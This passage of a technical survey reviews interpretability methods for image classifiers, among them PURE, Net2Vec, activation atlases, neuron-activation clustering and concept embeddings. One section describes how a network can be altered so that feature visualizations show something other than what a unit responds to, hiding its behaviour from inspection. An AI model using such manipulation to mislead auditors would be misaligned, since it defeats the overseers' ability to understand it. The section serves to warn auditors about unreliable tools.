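where D measures how different the images are and λ sets how much that counts. In the example with cats and cars, two images that both climbed towards the cat would score badly on D, so one of them might move to the car. This can reveal a facet that no photograph in the collection contains. However, the term rewards any difference, and two versions of the same cat may satisfy it as well as a cat and a car do. A larger λ pushes the images further apart, at the cost of activation.

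### Splitting a channel by what feeds it

Clustering whole activation vectors has another weakness. The vectors depend on everything in the image, so two photographs of cats can land in different clusters because one cat is on a lawn. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, instead cluster images by what contributed to the one channel they want to understand. For channel k, the contribution of each channel i in the layer below is

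R_i = A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i

where A is a channel's activation. This is the activation-times-gradient formula from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, with a hidden channel as the target in place of a class score.

Suppose a channel adds twice the value of a whisker channel to twice the value of a headlight channel and ignores a grass channel. Three photographs could activate it equally, at 6:

| Photograph | Activations (whiskers, headlights, grass) | Contributions |
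|---|---|---|
| Cat on a lawn | (3, 0, 5) | (6, 0, 0) |
| Cat on a sofa | (3, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0) |
| Car on a lawn | (0, 3, 5) | (0, 6, 0) |

Measured by activations, the two images with lawns are closer together (about 4.2) than the two images with cats (about 5). Measured by contributions, the two cat images are identical and the car image is about 8.5 from both, because grass has no effect on the channel and so doesn't count.

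Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the last hidden layers of three ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. For each channel, they took the 100 images that activated it most, computed the contributions for each image, and used k-means to split the images into two groups, which they call virtual neurons. Any other image is assigned to the group whose centre is closest to its contributions. The images for one ResNet-50 channel separated into printed letters and orcas. Those for another separated into badgers in one group and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs in the other.

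The PURE paper tested whether its groups were coherent by cropping each image to the part relevant to the channel and comparing the crops using CLIP, a separate image model that gives similar pictures similar vectors. The crops were more alike within PURE's groups, and differed more between groups, than those grouped by an earlier method that clustered activations. This held in all three networks and with two to five groups. PURE did almost as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, another image model.

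CLIP also gave a rough estimate of how common the problem is. For a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 channels, splitting the crops into two groups by their CLIP vectors produced groups that were much more uniform than the full set. Splitting made little difference for most of the others, so Dreyer and colleagues consider most channels fairly monosemantic. But they looked only at the 100 images that activated each channel most. If a channel's second feature activates it at 70% of the strength of its first, those images may all show the first feature, and the channel will appear to have only one. The number of channels with more than one feature is therefore probably higher than their results suggest.

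CLIP can also make a channel look more polysemantic than it is. One ResNet-50 channel seems to respond to triangular shapes, which appear both in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in different groups, although they are apparently two facets of one feature. No purely visual comparison can settle such cases, and Dreyer and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the groups.

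PURE sometimes groups photographs poorly. For one channel, the photographs of lacewings had such similar contributions that they formed their own group, regardless of what the other photographs showed. K-means also returns the requested number of groups for every channel, however many features the channel has. One channel that seemed to have three features was split poorly into two groups, and a channel with one feature still gets two virtual neurons.

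### Sampling below the top

Multifaceted visualization and PURE both divide up the strong responses. Studying weaker responses requires examples from the rest of the range. Fong and Vedaldi did this for several concepts in Net2Vec. They computed an IoU for each image, sorted the scores, and had the program select an example at every tenth of the ranking. On these images they drew the masks from the best single channel and from the learned combination of channels. Because the selection is automatic, nobody can choose to show only the good examples.

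The deciles cover only scores above zero, though. Suppose the best channel for dogs overlaps the dog in 120 out of 200 photographs. Examples from each decile of those 120 show the range from poor overlap to good, but none of the 80 photographs that the channel missed. Such misses are common in Net2Vec's results. A display by decile should therefore also give the share of images with no overlap, because leaving it out makes the single channel look better than it is.

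A list of top images can be badly misleading. Channel 96 of AlexNet's conv5 layer is the best single channel for segmenting trains, but when Fong and Vedaldi sorted images by how strongly they activated it, the first train came 27th. Someone who looked only at the top fifteen would not have connected the channel with trains. The learned combination of channels did better. Most of its top images showed trains or things that looked somewhat like them, including some buses and a washing machine, but the first and fourth didn't fit.

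Channel 96 can rank first at segmenting trains and still respond more strongly to other things, because the segmentation task uses only images that contain a train, while the channel's top images are the ones that activate it most, whatever they show. IoU deciles are also limited to images with trains, so they can reveal trains that the channel detects only partly, but not images without trains that also activate it.

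To find what the strongest examples leave out, a researcher has to sample images across the channel's range of activations, ignoring the labels, which gives a less tidy display. In the example with cats and cars, an activation of 3 could come from a cat face at some distance from the peak (t ≈ −0.6) or from a car front fairly close to its own peak (t = 1). A sample of images at that level would include both, showing that a researcher can't tell them apart from the activation alone. Looking only at the top of the range, above 4, would not reveal this overlap because all the images there are cats.

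### What people can predict from the examples

Another way to judge these displays is to test what people learn from them. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on channels throughout InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one channel and two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant had to pick the photograph that activated the channel strongly, so a guess would be right half the time. The reference images were either photographs or pictures made with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

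In the first experiment, 10 participants chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs and 82% with synthetic pictures. Without reference images, they performed close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs and, when right, about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied how many reference images people saw:

| Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic pictures |
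|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating | 73% | about 65% |
| Nine strongly and nine minimally activating | 91% | 72% |

Correcting for guessing makes the differences clearer. If people know the answer in a fraction p of the trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2, so p is twice the accuracy minus 1. By this estimate, people know the answer in about 30% of trials when they see a single synthetic picture, which is how papers often present a channel, and in about 82% when they see nine strong and nine weak photographs.

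Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference to people's accuracy. People were slightly more accurate on channels chosen for looking especially interpretable than on random ones, but this difference was not significant either. This is somewhat reassuring about the hand-picked channels in many papers. The channels that people found difficult seemed to have varied reference images or features with no obvious name.

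The results are strong evidence that a few extreme photographs help people predict extreme responses, but that is the easiest case. Borowski and colleagues deliberately chose the two new photographs from opposite ends of the range to get an upper limit on how useful the reference images could be. They note that people might do worse with less extreme photographs. Someone who understands only one of a channel's facets can still do well if that facet dominates the top of the range. Participants who see weakly activating reference images might also rule out the wrong photograph because it resembles them, as Colin and colleagues later noticed in their own trials.

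The comparison with synthetic pictures measures how well people predict a channel's responses more than how well they understand what causes them. If a wheel channel's top photographs all include roads, a participant who thinks the channel responds to roads will still usually pick the right photograph, because wheels and roads also appear together in the new photographs. A synthetic picture may show the wheel without the road, which is more accurate but gives the participant fewer clues. Borowski and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that explanations should mainly help people understand how a network treats natural images. That is a fair standard for predicting responses, but photographs can meet it without revealing what causes the activation.

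### When the picture and the channel come apart

The case for synthetic pictures depends on the channel treating them much as it treats photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which it doesn't. They wanted a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a doughnut when someone visualizes it. They started with InceptionV1's existing outputs for feathers, F, and doughnuts, D, and trained a small classifier, E, that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a picture from the visualization process. With a large constant k, the new unit A works like this:

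B = max(0, D − k · E)
C = max(0, F − k · (1 − E))
A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is pushed down to 0 and A equals F. During visualization, E is 0, so C is pushed down to 0 and A equals D. The ascent follows the doughnut output throughout. The classifier can easily distinguish visualizations from photographs because the visualization process starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph. In a separate test, it classified 99.49% of the images correctly.

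Geirhos and colleagues used copies of this circuit to change every visualization in the last layer. They could swap the visualizations of different classes or turn one into the Mona Lisa. The changes lowered InceptionV1's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also found a way to control the optimised pictures without a classifier. These pictures usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the method adds filters that stay at zero for natural images, held there by a large negative constant. Stronger activations during optimisation switch the filters on, and the filters then determine the picture. When they added such filters to a layer of ResNet-50, all 512 units in the layer produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

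Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit like the first one, so it matters mostly to an auditor whose network comes from someone with a reason to hide something. The second method is more worrying for everyday use because the gap it exploits already exists in ordinary networks. An optimised picture produces activations beyond those that photographs produce, so it can depend on behaviour that never affects a photograph.

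Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They made visualizations for its class outputs, ran them through the network, and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs of the same class, using rank correlation. They rescaled the result as

similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

where s_vis is the correlation between a visualization and photographs of its class, s_same is the correlation between two photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the correlation between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.12, 0.30 and 0.10, the similarity would be 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. A value of 1 means that the network processes the visualization of an airplane much like another photograph of an airplane, and 0 means that the visualization has no more in common with airplanes than a photograph of a pizza does.

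The similarity was close to zero in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the test supports. Photographs of airplanes share skies and runways, which raises s_same, but a good visualization may not need to include them. The correlation also covers a layer's whole output, so it can be low even if the few channels that matter for the class agree. The test covers only class outputs, whose pictures have to pass through the entire network. Still, the middle layers of InceptionV1 respond to textures and parts of objects, and a good picture of an airplane should share some of those with real airplanes. The low correlations in those layers are a good reason not to assume that a recognisable picture activates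 the class through the same intermediate activations as a photograph.

### What a maximum can guarantee

A better optimiser wouldn't remove the uncertainty entirely. Geirhos and colleagues proved that even if visualization worked perfectly, and gave the images that activate a unit most and least along with both activations, there would still be some uncertainty about the unit's response to other images.

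Consider an image with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and two possible units:

f(x) = 0.9 · x_1 + 0.1 · x_2
g(x) = 0.1 · x_1 + 0.9 · x_2

Suppose f and g are two functions of a two-pixel image. Both reach their maximum, 1, when both pixels are 1, and their minimum, 0, when both are 0, so their visualizations are identical. But for the image (1, 0), f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. We can't tell from the visualizations whether the response to this image will be closer to the top of the range or to the bottom.

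These units are weighted sums, and a neural network can behave in many more ways between its extremes. If the activations run from 0 to 1, always predicting 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5. The theorem shows that for neural networks in general, including trained ones, no method of predicting from the two extremes can guarantee a smaller maximum error. Knowing that a unit's response always rises as its inputs rise doesn't help. Among the cases the proof covers, full guarantees exist only when the unit is constant or a straight-line function of a single input. If someone knows that a unit's response changes slowly enough from one image to the next, they can at least tell which extreme a new response is closer to.

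This result covers the worst case. It doesn't mean that people will usually predict real channels badly, and participants in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues did much better than chance. Their photographs came from the ends of the range, and real channels are smoother and more regular than the worst functions a network could compute. But that regularity is an assumption, and a channel's two most extreme images can't confirm it. Images from the middle of the range can reveal some of the cases where it fails.

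### Extremes as a source of hypotheses

The strongest examples are still a good place to start, because an image that activates a channel very strongly probably shows clearly what the channel responds to, while a weak response can have many causes. An optimised picture also removes much of what merely appears alongside that feature in photographs. A researcher who sees wheels in both can reasonably hypothesise that the channel responds to wheels, without having chosen a concept in advance.

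The hypothesis then needs to be tested on other images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore rather than confirm, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples. They add that even this combination may be unreliable, because other researchers have shown that someone with access to the network can also manipulate which photographs activate its neurons most.

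Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, ran this kind of test on a large scale, though on neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They used digital twins, which are deep networks trained on recordings from the neurons to predict how those neurons respond to new images. The study covered 438 neurons in V1, an early visual area, and 205 in V4, a later one.

For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twin and took the 15 with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, described these images and wrote one short hypothesis about what activates the neuron and another about what suppresses it. An image generator then made new pictures from the hypotheses, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them. A hypothesis that fitted only the original 15 photographs would probably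 have failed this test.

When shown the new pictures meant to activate them, 96.1% of V4 neurons responded above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Only about 10% responded that strongly to randomly chosen photographs. Pictures meant to suppress the neurons pushed 97.6% of them below the 5th percentile. In V1, the activating pictures worked about as well, but the suppressing ones worked for only 56% of neurons, perhaps because it is hard to describe in words what suppresses an early visual neuron.

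This supports using extreme examples to form hypotheses, and it suggests that the weakest responses can be as informative as the strongest. It doesn't test the middle of the range, where a hypothesis could predict responses badly even if pictures based on it reliably produce very strong and very weak ones. The researchers also adjusted the pictures to each neuron's preferred position, size and orientation, which made success more likely. All the responses were the twins' predictions. A channel in an image classifier may also be harder or easier to describe than a neuron in V4.

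In a convolutional network, images that suppress a channel are easy to miss because the layer replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a channel computes 2 · wheels − 3 · fur before that step. A blank wall gives 0, and a dog with a fur value of 2 gives −6, which also becomes 0. A list of the least activating photographs is then an arbitrary selection from everything that gave zero. Sorting the photographs by their values before the replacement puts the dog at the bottom and makes the effect of fur visible.

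For a photograph of a dog next to a bicycle, with wheels and fur both at 2, the channel's value is 4 − 6 = −2, so it is inactive even though the wheels are visible. The channel's top photographs would contain wheels and no fur, and its optimised picture would be a wheel. Both would support the label "wheel detector", but neither would show that the channel fails to detect a wheel when a dog is standing beside it.

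## Mapping activations from a million images

An activation grid covers every position in a photograph, but only for that one photograph. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues call this a major weakness and compare it to looking at single trees when you want a map of the forest. They address it with the activation atlas, which turns activation vectors from a million photographs into one map of a layer. The atlas still starts from the vector at a position, so the main change is the number of examples. A million vectors can also span all of mixed4d's dimensions, which the vectors from one photograph can't.

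### How the map is made

The procedure for one layer of InceptionV1 is as follows.

1. Run a million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through the network. From each one, keep the activation vector at a single random position, avoiding the edges.
2. Place the vectors on a plane with t-SNE or UMAP, a method with the same purpose.
3. Lay a grid over the plane and average the vectors that fall in each cell.
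4. Synthesise a picture for each average, as in an activation grid.
5. Estimate how much the vectors in each cell contribute to each class, and label the cell with the class it supports most.

The third step averages the layer's full vectors, so the plane only determines which vectors are grouped together. Cells that contain more vectors can be drawn larger, which makes the atlas somewhat like a histogram.

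The labels come from activation times gradient, the attribution formula in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. For a cell with n vectors h_1 to h_n and a class score s,

average attribution = (1/n) · Σ_i h_i · ∇s(h_i)

A cell's attribution is the average of its vectors' contributions to a class score, so if three vectors contribute 4, 1 and 1 to the "sandbar" score, the attribution is 2. In early layers the averages are very small and the labels fairly arbitrary, because the same texture supports different classes in different surroundings.

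### What the maps showed

The atlas of mixed4c has animal heads at the top left. Below them come fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which blends into beaches and water. Other regions show text, fruit and people. ImageNet has very few classes for people, but they appear in many of its photographs. Cells in the people region support classes such as "hammer", "bow tie" and "basketball". A method like Net2Vec would have found this only if someone had thought to look for people.

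Atlases of different layers show features becoming more specific with depth. The mixed4a atlas has a vague area of mammals, and by mixed4b people and animals have separated. The cells that support "cabbage" contain nonspecific textures in mixed3b, leaves that could belong to any plant in mixed4c, and leaves curled into balls in mixed5b.

Features also combine in later layers. In mixed4c, sand and water have separate cells, both of which strongly support "sandbar", while in mixed5b one picture contains both. This makes sense because a position in a later layer draws on a much larger part of the photograph, which can include a whole shoreline.

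The same atlas can show which features support a class if each cell's opacity depends on its contribution to that class. For "fireboat", the visible cells in layer mixed4d show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so water is one of the features that distinguish the two classes at this layer. Carter and colleagues say they cherry-picked this comparison, so it illustrates how classes can share features but doesn't show how often they do.

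### Atlases of one class

A class atlas is a new map made from only the vectors that support a chosen class. The result depends on the rule for choosing vectors. One rule keeps a vector if it supports the chosen class more than any other. The other keeps every vector that contributes strongly to the class, even if it supports another class more.

Suppose a vector from a patch of fish adds 5 points to a fish class and 3 to "snorkel", while a vector from plain water adds 0.4 to "snorkel" and less to every other class. Selecting vectors whose largest contribution is to "snorkel" keeps the water and drops the fish. Selecting vectors that add at least 1 point to "snorkel" keeps the fish and drops the water. Someone looking for things that merely tend to accompany snorkellers would want to keep the fish.

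In the Google post announcing *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the class atlas for "red fox" contains pointy ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and woods or snow. The "artichoke" atlas includes purple flowers, presumably because artichokes have them. The "great white shark" atlas has the expected water and triangular fins, but also something that looks like a baseball.

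### Pasting a baseball next to a whale

Carter and colleagues suspected that the network used one detector for both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. To test this, they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top prediction changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

They found other candidates by plotting cells according to how much more they supported one class than another. One cell that favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" showed a round, shiny, metallic object and most strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Noodles favoured "wok" over "frying pan", probably because the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans.

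Single photographs couldn't establish any of this, so the researchers tested ten patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 photographs. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when the researchers could use the most effective size and the best of the four corners, partly because this gave them more attempts per photograph. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check whether the patches worked only by covering evidence for the original class.

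The success rates varied a lot. In a post about the same work, OpenAI reports 45% for the noodles and 93% for the most successful patches, so others must have done much worse than the average.

This is better evidence than the map alone provides. Specific objects often pushed the network towards the wrong answers predicted from the atlas. The experiment also tested the network's output, which looking at synthesised pictures cannot do.

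The baseball's effect on the answer is weaker evidence about the hidden layers, because the baseball might raise the shark score through the detector in the atlas or through some other response to a round white object on water. A researcher could test this by removing the direction for the baseball cell from the activations and checking whether the baseball still changes the answer. The photographs also came from the network's training set, and answers on new photographs might be easier or harder to change.

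Carter and colleagues tested only one network, and they say that many comparisons between classes don't reveal a usable patch and that some of the pictures have no effect when pasted in. The figure of 2 in 5 applies only to the ten patches they selected, so it doesn't estimate the chance that an arbitrary cell will yield a usable patch. Adversarial patches, which are optimised to fool a network, work far more reliably. The researchers' main point is that the atlas led them to weaknesses they hadn't known to look for.

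### What an average hides

The third step of the procedure, averaging, can create activation vectors that no photograph produced. If a cell contains two vectors, (1, 0) from a patch of sand and (0, 1) from a patch of water, their average is (0.5, 0.5). The fourth step then synthesises a picture with both sand and water, although each patch had only one of them.

A cell full of shoreline patches, each with the vector (0.5, 0.5), would give exactly the same picture. We therefore can't tell from the atlas whether a picture shows a feature that combines sand and water or two facets that happened to land in the same cell. The sandbar picture in mixed5b has the same ambiguity. The larger receptive field is a plausible explanation, but we would have to check the individual vectors in that cell to rule out averaging.

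Averaging hides a facet more completely when fewer of the vectors belong to it. With nine sand vectors and one water vector, the average is (0.9, 0.1), only about 6 degrees from pure sand, and the picture may show no water at all. Attributions can also cancel out when they are averaged, just as a channel's contributions at different positions can.

The length of the average can reveal some of this mixing. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the squared length of their average equals the average cosine between all pairs, counting each vector's pairing with itself:

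‖(1/n) · Σ_i u_i‖² = (1/n²) · Σ_i Σ_j u_i · u_j

The result is 1 for identical vectors and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). A low value indicates that the cell contains quite different vectors. The synthesised picture doesn't show this, because it is optimised mostly to match the direction of the average. Showing a few of the original patches beside each picture would be an even simpler check.

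Most cells probably mix their contents less than this example does, since UMAP is designed to place similar vectors close together. But a million vectors on a 20×20 grid still average at least 2,500 per occupied cell. A finer grid reduces the mixing but produces more pictures to look through. Carter and colleagues compare choosing the grid size to choosing the width of a histogram's bars, and admit that a bad choice can hide important features. In some of their displays, zooming in switches to a finer grid.

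The researchers also tried replacing the grid with clustering methods, including k-means. A cluster's centre is close to vectors that the network produces, while the average of a grid cell may not be. But the pictures looked worse to them, and separate clusters don't allow zooming. They leave open which approach is better. Their judgement of the pictures was subjective, and a picture that is easier to recognise isn't necessarily a more accurate summary.

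### Sampling and layout

An atlas can show only the features in its sample. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often enough, but rare features need more. If a feature appears in one photograph in 1,000 and covers 2% of the positions there, sampling one position per photograph will yield about 20 examples from a million photographs and about two from 100,000. Even 20 would barely affect the average in a cell with thousands of other vectors.

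The choice of photographs also affects the atlas. The people in the mixed4c atlas have rather uniform skin colour, which the researchers suspect reflects ImageNet's photographs.

Projecting hundreds of dimensions onto two loses information, and the layout can change with the method and its settings. The atlas has smooth paths, such as one from water through beaches to rocky cliffs and another along which the number of people increases. But the researchers traced these paths on the finished map and don't know what they look like in the full space.

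How much the layout changes from run to run may depend on the network. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) found that repeated UMAP runs gave very stable layouts for GPT-2, but for LLaMA, a few outlying points sometimes squeezed nearly all the others into a small area. In an atlas, that would crowd more vectors into each cell and make the averaging problem worse. The paper studies language models, so its results carry over to image networks only loosely.

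An atlas also loses compositional structure. A layer with several hundred channels can combine them in an enormous number of ways, but an atlas shows only combinations that occurred in the sample. It doesn't show which parts make up a combination, or how the network would respond to a new one.

Two atlases are also hard to compare, because similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of neighbouring layers or of two slightly different networks. Gilboa and Gur-Ari used atlases to compare narrow and wide networks, but they compared how recognisable the pictures were, which doesn't require matching up the maps.

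### Four pathologists and an atlas

The original article did not test whether people agree about what the cells show. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested this with microscope images of tissue in *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*. Their network, UNI, is a vision transformer, not a convolutional network. They took one vector for each whole image tile, so they did not have to choose a random position within it.

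Four pathologists independently labelled the synthesised picture in each cell. In the preprint *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Atlas | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Nine types of bowel tissue | 0.58 |
| Five cancers, adenocarcinomas merged | 0.82 |
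| Five cancers, all separate | 0.59 |
| Eleven cancers, adenocarcinomas merged | 0.37 |
| Eleven cancers, all separate | 0.11 |

People can therefore agree quite well on what an atlas shows when the categories are broad and look different, but they hardly agree when the categories are eleven separate cancers. At least one of the figures for separate cancers is unreliable, because Gustav and colleagues had to leave out more than half of the cells, which a pathologist had marked as uncertain.

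Pathologists also disagreed more about real images when the categories were finer. Gustav and colleagues conclude that the overlap in the atlases reflects real ambiguity in the tissue rather than an artefact of the pictures. That is probably partly true, since colon and rectum cancers look much alike under a microscope. But synthesis also loses information, since agreement on the nine tissue types was 0.75 for real images and only 0.31 for pictures optimised to maximise a class score. Averaging several cancers into one cell could also produce ambiguous pictures, and the study didn't separate that effect from the others.

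Agreement was higher on the tissue atlas (0.58) than on the pictures that maximised a class score (0.31). This is consistent with the idea that targets taken from real activations give more recognisable pictures than extreme targets do, but the two sets of pictures differ in several other ways that could also explain the gap.

Pathologists could agree on a label that doesn't fit most of the vectors in a cell. Labels based on attribution provide some evidence that the pathologists' labels do fit, since in the tissue atlas they matched each pathologist's labels about as well as the pathologists' labels matched one another. The researchers chose layer 14 of 24 for the main analysis after inspecting all the layers, so the others would probably have given less readable atlases.

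### Clustering images without a map

In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) group whole images by their activations in a layer. They show the images themselves instead of synthesised pictures, and they do not use the projection.

Each channel's sheet of activations is first reduced to one or two numbers, so that a dog on the left of a photograph doesn't look different from a dog on the right. The mean alone can't distinguish a strong response in one place from a weak response everywhere, but the mean and standard deviation together can. For example, on a sheet with four positions, the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a mean of 1, but their standard deviations are about 1.7 and 0. In an early layer of Inception V3, a later relative of InceptionV1, using both numbers put most of the images with artificial white backgrounds into a single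 group. Using only the maximum mixed them with images that just contained white areas.

Next, they divide each channel's values by its largest absolute activation, so that channels with a wide range don't dominate. They then run HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups. Unlike k-means, it doesn't require the user to guess the number of groups, but the user still sets a minimum group size. The default is five, so a group can consist of as few as five images.

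Showing real images lets a reader follow a photograph through the network, which an atlas can't do. In ResNet50, one photograph of a moving van was grouped first with objects in nature, then with vehicles, and finally with moving vans. The same approach works across networks with different channels, because the images stay the same.

One group in a late layer of ResNet50 V2 contained people holding fish. The researchers found that almost all of ImageNet's training photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, showed someone holding the fish. The network might therefore have learned the person along with the fish, but the group alone isn't enough to confirm this.

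Clustering whole images also loses the distinction between positions within an image. A photograph of a dog on a lawn gets one summary for both the dog and the grass, whereas an atlas could sample either. The groups depend on which images are supplied. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Bäuerle and colleagues found a group of night scenes in the training images but not in the test images. More images generally produced more and finer groups. Eight machine learning practitioners who named some of the groups mostly agreed with one another, but the study was informal and the researchers had chosen the examples.

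### Grouping channels

We can also group the channels instead of the images. Two channels that respond to dogs' noses should share many of their top photographs. If each has 200 top photographs and they share 50, the IoU of the two sets is 50/(200 + 200 − 50), or about 0.14.

A channel for cars and a channel for roads will often respond to the same photographs, so a second comparison checks whether two channels are active at the same positions within those photographs. Car and road channels mostly aren't, so they go into separate groups. A map can still place channels near each other if they often respond to the same photographs, which shows that dog faces and dog tails are related without treating them as one feature.

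Grouping channels shows directly which ones carry a feature, which an atlas doesn't. Bäuerle and colleagues note that it can help find redundant channels to remove, but that it isn't designed to find the concepts a whole layer represents. A group is a list of channels without weights, so it doesn't define a direction. Each channel also belongs to only one group, so a channel that responds to both cats and cars can't be split between a cat group and a car group.

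### An atlas of what suppresses a channel

An ordinary atlas positions each image according to the whole layer's activations. For a photograph showing a dog beside a bicycle, it would not show how fur suppresses a wheel channel. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) presents an atlas for such cases that maps attributions instead of activations.

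Hamblin and colleagues compute the contributions from an earlier layer to one channel or direction with activation times gradient, as PURE does. For the image of the bicycle and the dog, wheels contribute +4 and fur contributes −6, so the attribution vector is (4, −6). Its sum, −2, is the channel's value before the network replaces negative values with zero. The researchers call an image "tense" if it has large contributions of both signs. An image of a blank wall also gives a final output of zero, but it isn't tense because its vector is (0, 0).

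The method starts with 100,000 ImageNet photographs and keeps the 10,000 with the longest attribution vectors, which removes blank walls and anything else that hardly affects the target. It then arranges the vectors with UMAP, averages them within grid cells and synthesises a picture for each average. The pictures use absolute values, so (4, −6) becomes (4, 6) and both the wheel and the fur can appear. A coloured border shows how strongly the finished picture activates the target.

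One channel in mixed3b appeared to be suppressed by low frequencies, meaning smooth areas with little detail. The atlas has a region where exciting and suppressing patterns meet and the channel responds only moderately. The negative weights serve to keep the channel from responding too strongly to images that contain some of what it detects.

Averaging is a worse problem in an attribution atlas because it can combine positive and negative values from different photographs. If a cell contains (4, 0) from a bicycle and (0, −6) from a dog, the average is (2, −3). The cell's picture will show a wheel and fur together, and its average will have both positive and negative values although neither photograph's vector did. Anyone using the atlas to study suppression should therefore check the individual vectors in cells with mixed signs.

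Hamblin and colleagues raise a different difficulty, superposition. If features overlap in the earlier layer, an unrelated feature can push the target up through some channels and down through others. The photograph then looks tense, although nothing in it is relevant to the target. They confirmed in small artificial networks that this can happen.

For InceptionV1, they measured how many different photographs a selection method picks for a set of channels:

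uniqueness = number of distinct photographs / (number of channels × photographs per channel)

Uniqueness is 1 when no photograph appears twice, and 10/200 = 0.05 when 20 channels have identical lists of ten photographs. It stayed close to 1 in every layer for photographs chosen for strong activation, but was much lower in the deeper layers for those chosen for long attribution vectors. In those layers, the same photographs appeared repeatedly for unrelated channels.

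Superposition would make some photographs rank high for dozens of channels, but a photograph that strongly activates the earlier layer as a whole would also tend to have long attribution vectors for many targets. In either case, such a photograph is poor evidence about any one channel, and the attribution atlas of a deep layer may contain many of them.

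## One concept vector per image, and how the vectors spread

Net2Vec fits one vector to all the images of a concept, and an activation atlas averages the vectors in each cell. Both combine images before a researcher can see how they differ. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, instead fit a separate concept vector to each image and then study the whole set. A single direction is a fair summary of "car" if photographs of cars all produce similar vectors, but it will probably miss some of the vectors if they fall into several groups.

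### Fitting a vector to one image

The fitting step needs a photograph, a layer and a mask that marks the concept's pixels. It looks for one weight per channel, so that the weighted sum of the channels' sheets reproduces the mask. The predicted mask is

M(x; v) = σ( resize( Σ_k v_k · A_k(x) ) )

where A_k(x) is channel k's sheet, v_k is its weight, σ is the sigmoid function, and the resizing brings the sum to 100×100 pixels. A pixel belongs to the mask if M is above ½, which happens wherever the weighted sum is positive.

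The match between the predicted mask and the labelled one is

match = (1/N) · Σ [ α · L · M + (1 − α) · (1 − L) · (1 − M) ]

where the sum runs over all N pixels, L is 1 on the concept and 0 elsewhere, and α is 1 minus the fraction of this image that the concept fills. The paper prints this expression as a loss to minimise, but it rises as the masks agree better, so a minus sign seems to be missing. Suppose the concept fills a tenth of the image. A perfect mask scores 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18. A blank mask and a completely full one both score 0.09, so marking nothing has no advantage over marking everything.

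The weights start at zero, and the optimiser adjusts them 50 times. It can get stuck at a poor solution, and the final mask sometimes doesn't overlap the object at all. In tests on 950 images, this happened for at most 1.2% of images in any layer of one convolutional network, MobileNetV3, but for 22% in one layer of another, YOLOv5. Some failures involve objects so small that they disappear when the labelled mask shrinks to 100×100.

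Most of the experiments use MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Mikriukov and colleagues took 3,212 masks from 2,382 of its validation photographs, covering 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals. They also used PASCAL VOC, a simpler collection with 20 concepts, and 165 photographs of capybaras, which the networks had not seen in training.

Three of the six networks are convolutional. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet are classifiers, and YOLOv5 is a detector, which draws boxes around objects. The other three are transformers. ViT and SWIN are classifiers, and DETR is a detector that runs a transformer on the output of a convolutional network. For the transformers, the researchers put the patches back on their original grid and treated the result like a block of convolutional activations.

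### Near cars and distant cars

Mikriukov and colleagues look for groups among the vectors in two ways. The first, hierarchical clustering, starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least variance, until only one group remains. These merges form a tree, and cutting it at some height gives a set of groups. The second method projects the vectors onto a plane with UMAP and fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the points as overlapping bell-shaped clouds. They choose the number of clouds using a standard criterion that penalises extra ones.

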